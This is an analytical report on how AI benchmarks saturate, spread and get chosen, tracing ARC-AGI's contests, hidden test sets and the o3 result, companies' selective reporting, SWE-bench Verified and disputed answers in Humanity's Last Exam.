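| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Age mattered, but use made no significant difference after allowing for age |
| Templated benchmarks saturate faster than others | No significant difference |

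The effect of age looks modest in a direct comparison. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. But when the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent factors. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index, but it used many properties and only 60 benchmarks, so it might fit new benchmarks much less well.

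The finding on test size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes *n*, the number of questions. If models had the same scores on a version of Math-500 with 50,000 questions, the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. This is reasonable because a longer test can detect smaller differences. By the usual formula, quadrupling the number of questions halves the uncertainty. But long tests are expensive to write and run. A full run of a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 costs tens of thousands of dollars, even though the test has only 55 games.

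Expert writing is the design choice with the best results. Experts wrote 24 of the benchmarks in the sample and crowdworkers wrote 18, while the rest are wholly or partly synthetic. The crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. They mention ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert designs that had stayed unsaturated for years. Math-500 is a counterexample, because experts wrote its problems and it still became saturated. The safest interpretation is that experts can write harder questions than crowdworkers, and that models take longer to learn to answer hard questions.

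Renewing a benchmark's questions had limited benefit in two cases that Akhtar and colleagues examine. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly to keep them out of training data, yet its index was 0.99, although the top models scored only about 79%. LiveCodeBench, a renewed set of programming problems, had an index of 0.77. New questions of the same kind can't be in old training data, but they are no better at separating models of similar ability. Renewal should help more when the new questions are also harder, as in Dynabench, where people continually collected questions designed to defeat current models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewal on these grounds, but their evidence is a handful of examples.

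Popular tests dominate the sample because the main search included only benchmarks that appeared in several developers' reports. The study therefore provides little evidence about tests that nobody adopted, and may understate the effect of popularity.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The ARC tests show how a maintainer can hide tasks and still test models that it doesn't control. ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games:

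| Set | Games | Who sees them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Showing people the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | The maintainer, and AI companies' servers during a test | Scores for leading commercial models |
| Private | 55 | The maintainer and a few trusted partners | The annual prize competition |

The middle set exists because companies don't hand over their best models. To test one, the maintainer has to send the tasks to the company's servers, where the company could in principle record them. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires companies to agree not to keep the data. The policy says tasks may still leak over time, and it relies on new versions of the benchmark, released roughly once a year, to supply fresh tasks. Competition entries run offline on Kaggle, a site that hosts programming contests, so the private tasks never leave the maintainer's control.

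Anyone can train on the public tasks, so the maintainer, ARC Prize, uses them to check for overfitting, which means learning particular tasks instead of the skill behind them. When it verifies an outside submission, it compares the scores on the public and semi-private sets and accepts the result only if they differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the gap in difficulty between the two sets varies by version. A system that scored 80% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and 60% on the semi-private ones would fail the check, probably because its developer had tuned it to the public tasks.

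The check can't detect a leak of the semi-private tasks. If a developer had trained on both sets, both scores would be high and the difference small, so the submission would pass. ARC Prize therefore also tracks the gap between the two sets over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of exposure. But the gap can also shrink without a leak, because both scores approach 100% as models improve.

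### Why hidden tests saturate too

The finding that private benchmarks saturate like public ones is only weak evidence against all this effort, partly because it rests on so few private benchmarks. The February preprint counts 8 among the 60, and copies of the conference paper by Akhtar and colleagues give either 8 or 4. Suppose that half of all public benchmarks are saturated and that secrecy halves the risk. We would then expect 2 of 8 private benchmarks to be saturated instead of 4, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

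But there is also a good reason to expect the result. Suppose the maintainer of the invented bus timetable test hides all the timetables. A developer can no longer train a system to recall that the answer to task 4 is 13:45, but can still generate a million similar timetables to train it on, or build a system that is better at reading tables of any kind. Either would raise the score on the hidden tasks, and once several developers had done it, the test would be saturated.

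The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have trained models on lookalikes of the puzzles in the first two versions of its test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. A developer would ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the style of the public ones, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. The evidence is indirect. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC material in training, but that material may have been the public puzzles, which have been freely available for years, rather than lookalikes.

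Scores have also risen sharply on the private set, which no AI company's servers have received. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. One of the year's systems shows how this could happen without leaked answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a set of agents built on an open-source language model and run without internet access. For each puzzle, several agents separately write and test small programs to turn the input grid into the output grid, and another agent reviews and corrects their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in design and training, none of them decisive. Some might help with other problems, but others were clearly made for this contest.

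Secrecy therefore helps people interpret a score more than it extends the test's useful life. When a public benchmark saturates, outsiders can't easily tell whether the models learned the skill or just the answers. If the benchmark is private and well kept, they can largely rule out that the models learned the answers. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that saturation is good news if the test is sound and the models have really mastered the task.

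To guard against lookalikes as well, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 made the hidden games different from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for each public game, with little overlap in their rules. The designers also considered any two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

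This makes overfitting harder but also harder to detect. Comparing public and hidden scores works best when the two sets are equally difficult, as they nearly are in ARC-AGI-2, where the limit is 3 points. In ARC-AGI-3 the limit is 15 points, and the foundation describes the public games as easier in its technical report but as harder in its testing policy, where it expects higher scores on the semi-private games. Until the foundation clarifies which set is easier, a gap of 10 points in either direction could be a sign of overfitting or of a difference between the games.

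## How ARC-AGI was spread

In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that it wanted ARC-AGI to become "an academic, policy, and industry standard" for measuring AGI and steering work towards it. It claimed to be good at building benchmarks that last and at getting the AI community to use them. By then the test was five years old, and ARC Prize's founders had been promoting it for most of a year.

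### Free data and small contests

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, with *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet made 800 of the puzzles public and kept others private for scoring.

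Because the data was free, outsiders could do work that the maintainer hadn't done. Only two people had tried the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at New York University later gave 400 of the public puzzles to ten online workers each, and that 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

In 2020 Chollet ran a contest on Kaggle with $20,000 in prizes, and 913 teams entered. The winner, who used the name icecuber, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force program that tried combinations of handwritten grid operations until one fitted the examples. No deep learning entry scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles.

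Lab42, a Swiss research non-profit, then hosted two more contests, called ARCathons, each with $100,000 in prizes. According to ARC Prize, 118 teams entered in 2022 and just over 265 in 2023. The 2022 contest offered five times as much money as the one on Kaggle but drew about an eighth as many teams. This is probably largely because Kaggle already had many programmers on its site, though some people may also have lost interest in a test that nobody was close to beating. By early 2024 the best score had slowly risen to 33%.

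From 2020 onwards, ARC-AGI had free data, a hidden test set and prize money, but it remained "relatively obscure", as its own promoters later put it. One likely reason is that companies had no high scores to announce. As late as 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%.

### Prize money and a publicity campaign

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, decided in early 2024 to make ARC-AGI better known. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition*, Greg Kamradt remembers Knoop's pitch as "ARC-AGI, we gotta make it huge." Kamradt joined Knoop, Chollet and the designer Bryan Landers, and they launched the ARC Prize on Kaggle on 11 June 2024. They modelled it on the Scroll Prize, a contest to read charred Roman scrolls.

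The prizes totaled more than $1 million, which ARC Prize says was Kaggle's largest pool at the time. The first team to reach 85% on the private puzzles would receive $600,000. Smaller sums went to the leading scores and the best papers, so a researcher with a new idea could win money despite a mediocre score.

Teams had to publish their code to win any money for a score. MindsAI had the top score, 55.5%, but gave up its prize to keep its method secret. The ARChitects won with 53.5% and published their code. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the next year's winning team built on their program. The rule thus let teams start from the previous year's winning work, much as TREC's workshops had spread search methods.

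The organisers also worked to find an audience. Knoop and Chollet appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on launch day, and the team toured 14 university AI programmes in the autumn. The project offered the public a daily puzzle. The ARC Prize blog's index lists 19 posts and newsletters between the launch and 20 December. Kamradt describes "treating our competition like a start up and analyzing the funnel", which means tracking how many visitors go on to enter. At the end of the year the project had 3,400 members on its Discord chat server and 15,400 followers on Twitter, a respectable following for a benchmark but not a mass audience.

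A second leaderboard offered no prizes but turned out to be important, because it let the organisers publish results for new commercial models without waiting for their developers to take an interest. Kaggle entries ran offline on about $10 worth of computing, which ruled out the leading commercial models. The new leaderboard allowed these models, with up to $10,000 of computing per entry, and the organisers scored them on the semi-private puzzles. In September, for instance, they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 18%.

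When the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. The prize money was fifty times that of 2020, but only 57% more teams entered. The money may have had a larger effect on who took part than on how many did. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on the puzzles, and that it had heard of several large companies starting internal projects.

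Scores also rose faster. They took about four years to go from 20% to 33%, then five months to reach 55.5%. Chollet and colleagues attribute the slow years to a lack of progress towards AGI, but it may also be that too few people were trying. Teams in 2020 had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all using some form of brute force, so a determined effort to combine their programs could have scored well above 20%. But test-time training, an important method in 2024, did require a new idea. It trains a system further on the examples in each puzzle before the system answers. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman began using it in 2023, before the million-dollar contest, which gave other teams a reason to copy it.

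### The o3 result

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI presented its o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two levels of computing, with 6 samples per puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
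| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for the model, and they have changed since they were first published. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quoted $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, but the same run is now listed at $66,772. The run used 111 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the estimate rose from about $60 per million tokens to about $600. ARC Prize later adopted $80 per million, the price of a related model. The other three rows match that price, but the row for this run apparently still uses $600. At $80, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. At any of these prices, o3 cost more than a person, whom ARC Prize could pay about $5 per puzzle.

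OpenAI announced its ARC-AGI scores on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of livestreams, and Kamradt appeared alongside its executives. Less than three weeks later, Knoop and Chollet wrote that "nearly everyone in tech has heard of it". They were promoting the benchmark and may have exaggerated, but they were crediting OpenAI's launch event with doing more to make it known than their own six months of podcasts and tours.

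OpenAI got a striking score from an outside tester, and ARC-AGI reached OpenAI's audience. But the score was striking only because of the years of failure before it. If Chollet had first released the same puzzles in November 2024, nobody would have known that GPT-3 scored zero on them, or that well-funded teams had spent months stuck below 60%. Because of the campaign, the organisers were also ready to run the test when OpenAI had something to show. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have picked the puzzles without the campaign, though a little-known test would have made a poor centrepiece for a launch.

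The result came from a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was permitted, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was also a different model. At the time of the result, ARC Prize did warn its new audience that "passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the forthcoming second version of the benchmark.

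ARC-AGI-1 became famous in the same month that its maintainer described it as saturating. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5%, and a combination of many low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. Without a successor, the publicity would have gone to a test that could measure little further progress.

### A foundation, a second version and four model cards

Knoop and Chollet had paid for everything so far. In January 2025 they turned the project into a non-profit foundation with Kamradt as president. A foundation can accept donations, test each new model and employ people to build the next version, so the work can continue after a contest's prize money runs out. The foundation also took up policy work, including recommendations to the US government.

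ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement, though Chollet's team had been working on it since 2022. It kept the format but used harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) offered another $1 million in prizes, and the winning contest score fell to 24.03%.

Commercial models scored higher than the contest winner but cost more to run. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, compared with the winner's 20 cents. The startup Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

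In the same year, according to ARC Prize (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores on their model cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and tests. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that this made ARC-AGI "an industry standard benchmark for AI reasoning". The benchmark's maintainer has an interest in saying so, but the claim holds up reasonably well. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* kept a test if at least two of five developers cited it, and four leading developers reported ARC-AGI scores. ARC-AGI had therefore become a de facto standard for measuring reasoning, though not AGI.

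Industry was one of the three audiences named in January. The evidence that academics have adopted ARC-AGI is more scattered. The number of papers submitted to the contest nearly doubled, to 90, and outside researchers had produced enough work for a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A model card does little to show that policymakers use the benchmark.

The foundation's success with companies also made it more dependent on them. It needs their permission to test a model before release, and its website lists Google and xAI as supporters. Such ties are hard to avoid for anyone who tests unreleased models. But the foundation's standing now depends partly on companies continuing to cite its scores, which they can stop doing if they dislike the results.

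### Three years of contest figures

The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first. Tufa Labs came second and won a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
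| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Top private score, ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | – | – |
| Top private score, ARC-AGI-2 | – | 24.03% | 91.25% |
| Top private score, ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | 72.56% |

The number of teams in the contest barely changed in 2025, even though the o3 announcement had just made ARC-AGI famous and companies were adding it to their model cards. The number of teams then rose almost sixfold. Participation and industry adoption evidently don't rise together, so a large contest is weak evidence that a test has become a standard.

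Entries per team stayed between 10 and 13 throughout, so the growth in 2026 came from new teams. There are several plausible causes. The 2026 figures combine two Kaggle contests and may count some teams twice. The prizes had doubled to $2 million. AI coding agents had also become good enough to write much of an entry, or to serve as one. Frieder, for example, ran a free language model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

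The organisers had also made entry easier by supplying working templates, and they told newcomers that copying one was the fastest way to start. In the first round of interim prizes for ARC-AGI-3, which closed on 30 June 2026, ARC Prize gave second and third place to entries built on an official template. The number of papers probably jumped for similar reasons, since AI has also made papers easier to write.

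### Spreading a test through software alone

Many benchmarks spread through software that runs them, without prizes or podcasts. The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free library with dozens of academic tests. To add another, a researcher writes a short file that specifies where to download the questions, how to phrase the prompt and how to score the answers. Anyone with the library can then run that test by name on most language models. In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) released Inspect, which does a similar job and can also run agents that use tools. Both libraries can fetch questions from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets.

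A library of tests removes most of the work of trying one. That weakens the advantage of an established benchmark, because a laboratory can add a rival to its usual tests in an afternoon. But the library makes every test it contains easier to try, so it gives people little reason to care about any one of them.

In 2023, Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's library to rank openly available models on a small, fixed set of tests. Developers needed their models to do well on these tests to be noticed, until Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025. One of the tests was a set of school science questions called the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC. Chollet's puzzles were originally called ARC too, and were renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks.

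Distributing a test as software also works better for public questions than hidden ones, because anyone who downloads the test can read it. ARC Prize gives away public tasks and starter code for people to practise with, and runs the hidden tasks itself. Hidden testing is slower and more expensive than distributing a library, but each published score then comes from the maintainer, which is partly why people took OpenAI's announcement seriously.

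### What "enduring" means

The foundation's stated mission is to guide researchers, industry and regulators towards AGI "through enduring benchmarks". The record of its three versions on hidden tasks looks like this:

| Version | Launch | Score above 50% | Score above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024, after about 5 years | December 2024, after about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By December 2025, within 9 months | By December 2026, within 21 months |
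| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | By September 2026, within 6 months | Not by December 2026 under the standard harness |

The 85% column makes ARC-AGI-2 look rather harder than it was, because it uses the contest result. Contest entries had to solve 240 puzzles in 12 hours without internet access, an average of three minutes each, and systems without these limits scored much higher. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had reached 75% on the public puzzles by Christmas 2025.

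Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for a few months and then rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) traces the best verified score from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. It was 62.7% by early September. In December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Test settings account for part of such differences, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July. Because this version also counts moves, a score of 50% does not mean that a model completed half of the games.

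The obvious explanation for the later versions' shorter useful lives is that AI improved much faster after 2024, but attention may also have contributed. Few people tried to solve ARC-AGI-1 for most of its five years, whereas ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were well known from release and had large prizes. If attention did contribute, the campaign that made ARC-AGI a standard also shortened each version's useful life. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, but most of the benchmarks in their sample were popular. Models improved as attention to ARC-AGI grew, and three versions are too few to separate the two effects.

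The second and third versions of ARC-AGI have not been enduring as single tests, but the foundation has come to use the word differently. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that a useful benchmark needs a team that studies the technology and adapts the test year after year. It quotes Chollet's criterion that AGI has been reached when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, each version is expected to be beaten, and the benchmark endures as long as the team can produce another.

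The ARC Prize Foundation began designing a third version of ARC-AGI before it released the second. Under the rules in its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 would be the second version's last year on Kaggle, and the top score would win the grand prize even if no one reached 85%. A fourth version is due in early 2027.

The ARC-AGI series can outlast its individual tests only while somebody pays for it, which so far has meant funding a new benchmark, new human trials and a new prize about every year. It also needs something constant across versions. The puzzles became harder in the second version and were replaced by games in the third, but all three versions used tasks that untrained people could do. Faisal says ARC-AGI-4 aims to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with new ideas. If ordinary volunteers can't solve the new tasks, Chollet's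 criterion will no longer apply to them, and the fourth version will have little in common with the first beyond its name and maintainer.

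## Why AI companies report some benchmarks and not others

OpenAI made ARC-AGI famous when it chose to include the score in its launch event. Most benchmarks also reach customers and journalists through release announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark they found in the main announcements for 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

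### Many tests, few of them shared

The announcements contained 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Only about 17 were used by six or more of the 11 developers. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and it appeared in fewer than half of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

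Customers who want to compare two new models will often find few scores in common. Some of this is to be expected, because the study covers models that produce images, audio or video as well as text, and coding tests don't apply to video models. But developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The labels apparently depended more on how each company wanted to present its model than on the test.

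Many of the benchmarks come from industry. Across the sample, 43.9% of benchmark authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% had an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the new benchmarks that Western developers used, 64.5% of authors had an industry affiliation. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

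The study is stronger evidence that industry's share of tests is large than that it has grown, because it covers only one year of announcements. The older tests in the sample are those still in use in 2025, while the new ones include company tests that may be used for only one launch. If academic tests stay in use longer, industry's share would look higher among new tests even if it had never changed.

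### How the study ranks popularity

A simple count of releases would give too much weight to the habits of developers that release many models. Baack and colleagues instead rank each benchmark by the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(developers that highlighted it × releases that highlighted it)

Here is how the score works for three invented tests:

| Test | Developers | Releases | Popularity |
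|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 24 | √24 = 4.9 |
| Coding | 3 | 24 | √72 = 8.5 |
| Science | 6 | 12 | √72 = 8.5 |

Algebra and coding each have 24 releases, but algebra scores lower because all of its releases come from one developer. Coding and science get the same score, although science has twice as many developers. A high score can therefore come from wide use or from a few developers using a test repeatedly.

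The ranking also hides large differences between groups of developers. These are the positions of seven well-known tests. Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
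| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

AIME 2025 ranked first overall but not in any of the four groups. MMLU still ranked sixth among open-weight models but had fallen to 35th among closed ones. A test can evidently remain a de facto standard for some developers after others have largely abandoned it.

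### Why ARC-AGI is not in the top 15

ARC-AGI is not in the study's top 15, although its maintainer had called it an industry standard for the same year. *ARC Prize 2025* based that description on the model cards of four leading companies. Both accounts can be accurate because they are based on different counts.

A model card has room for dozens of results, while an announcement is a form of advertising with limited space for them. Baack and colleagues left model cards out because they wanted to know how companies present their models to the public. They also included seven developers besides those four and counted repeated use of a benchmark.

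If each of the four companies had also put ARC-AGI in one announcement, its popularity score would be √(4 × 4) = 4. HMMT 2025, another student mathematics contest, ranked fifteenth. It appeared in 16% of releases, or at least 15 announcements, and both Western and Chinese developers used it, so its score was at least √(2 × 15) ≈ 5.5. All four companies could therefore have reported ARC-AGI without it making the list. The study also ranks AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separately. If it did the same with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each would have scored lower than the two combined.

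ARC Prize's claim is therefore true of those four companies' model cards. It is too broad for the industry as a whole, where developers were much more likely to advertise a score in competition mathematics.

### What a company gains from a test

Outsiders can't see the scores a company left out, so they have to infer its reasons from the ones it published. One likely reason for choosing a benchmark is that it leaves room to show a gain. A model that scores 91% on MMLU can improve by at most nine points. Humanity's Last Exam offered much more room. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* by the exam's makers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Among closed models, which include most of the strongest, Humanity's Last Exam ranked 29 places above MMLU.

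The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam to leave room for scores to rise. Experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions. Each question first went to several leading models, and only questions the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and 2,500 made it into the public exam.

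This filter can exaggerate the progress of later models. If two equally good models can each answer a different tenth of the candidate questions, and the organisers remove everything the first can answer, the first will score zero on the remaining questions and the second about 11%. The makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

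A company has more reason to report a test when its rivals report it. If every competitor publishes a result on GPQA Diamond, leaving it out suggests a poor score. This helps explain why the same few tests recur across the industry. A developer can also report tests that no other developer uses, choosing those on which its model looks best.

Selective reporting can be very misleading even when every published score is correct. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, so it has a 50% chance of winning each test. If the developer runs 20 independent tests and publishes five, there is a 99.4% chance that it can choose five its model won. If it had to report the same five tests as its rival, the chance of winning all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Real test results are related to one another, so the exact figures would differ, but a shared set of tests makes this kind of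 selection much harder.

Cost also affects which benchmarks companies report. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so a program can check them instantly. Humanity's Last Exam accepts only multiple-choice and short answers, and uses another model to judge whether, for example, a decimal and a fraction are the same answer. Developers can run such tests repeatedly while they are still working on a model. Tests that need experts to read long answers are slower and more expensive.

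Even when scoring is automatic, a result can be expensive to obtain, because a developer can often raise the score by paying for more computing. ARC Prize therefore wants companies to publish the cost next to the score, and argues that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". Its *ARC Prize 2025* also mentions a common criticism, that companies train models for the tests they intend to advertise. A company that has done this has another reason to keep reporting its score on the test.

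Finally, a test can show off a company's product. Over 2025, announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge and more tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. All 12 planning benchmarks in the study came out that year. What companies sell may also explain why MMMU, which requires a model to interpret images, ranked second among Western developers but 30th among Chinese ones. Baack and colleagues found no tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt or of how models portray race and gender. Companies usually put such results in the model card, where fewer customers will see them.

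### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified offered companies most of these advantages at once. The original SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Scoring a task works like this:

1. The system receives the bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed.
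2. It edits the code, without seeing the tests that will decide its score.
3. A program runs tests that failed before the original programmers' fix and passed after it. If they pass now, the bug is gone.
4. The program also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.
5. The system gets credit only if it passes both sets of tests.

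OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, an ability it treats as a safety risk. But some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a report that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the function display a warning with specific wording. The report didn't mention a warning, and the original programmers chose the wording in a later discussion.

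OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. In August 2024, OpenAI and the original benchmark's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks. They also released a new harness that runs each task in its own sealed software environment, which made the results easier to reproduce.

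The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each group of similarly difficult tasks, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had been faulty rather than just hard. Competitors' models could also score higher on the new set, which probably made those companies more willing to adopt a test that OpenAI had edited.

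SWE-bench Verified ranked fifth among both Western and Chinese developers in 2025, an unusually even result. It had been published more than four months before the year began. Baack and colleagues mistakenly date it to 2025 and describe it as by far the most widely adopted benchmark published that year, so their comparison overstates how quickly it spread.

Groups outside the companies also used the test. SWE-bench runs a public leaderboard for it, and Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* covers it as part of a university project comparing AI agents. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's tasks were still faulty, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

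### Why criticism did little to slow Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI analysis, and that the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. About a month after the exam's launch, Scale AI had offered a reward for finding serious errors, but many apparently remained.

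The online summary *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) puts expert disagreement lower, at 15.4% for the whole exam and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Even these rates are high for an exam that is supposed to have clear, verifiable answers.

Companies used the exam more after the July audit than before it. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in release announcements came after the audit, whereas about half would have if companies had used it at a steady rate since it appeared in January 2025. The criticism clearly didn't deter most companies, but it may have slowed the exam's growth, since new tests often gain users during their first year.

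They had some reason not to worry about the disputed answers. Biology and medicine make up 11% of the exam and chemistry 7%, so if FutureHouse's rate holds across those questions, about 5% of the exam has disputed answers. GPT-5 was getting three-quarters of the questions wrong, so bad answer keys could explain only a small part of its failures, and rival models were graded against the same answers. The errors matter more as scores rise, because a model that answered every question correctly would still lose about five points. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *HLE-Verified* that faulty questions can also distort comparisons between models, and they have produced a corrected version of the exam.

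FutureHouse had also released a corrected set, but only for biology and chemistry. A company that switched to it would have had fewer published scores to compare its own with. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench had a much greater effect on what companies reported, but in different circumstances. OpenAI was a leading developer and had the support of the benchmark's creators, and its corrected version gave models higher scores. Two cases can't establish which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that finding errors in a popular test is not enough to change which version companies use.

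### What buyers do with the scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) traces benchmarks back to tests of hardware speed, which helped customers choose among a growing range of computers. Government buyers relied heavily on standardised tests because they had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, whereas private companies sometimes preferred cheaper and less rigorous methods.

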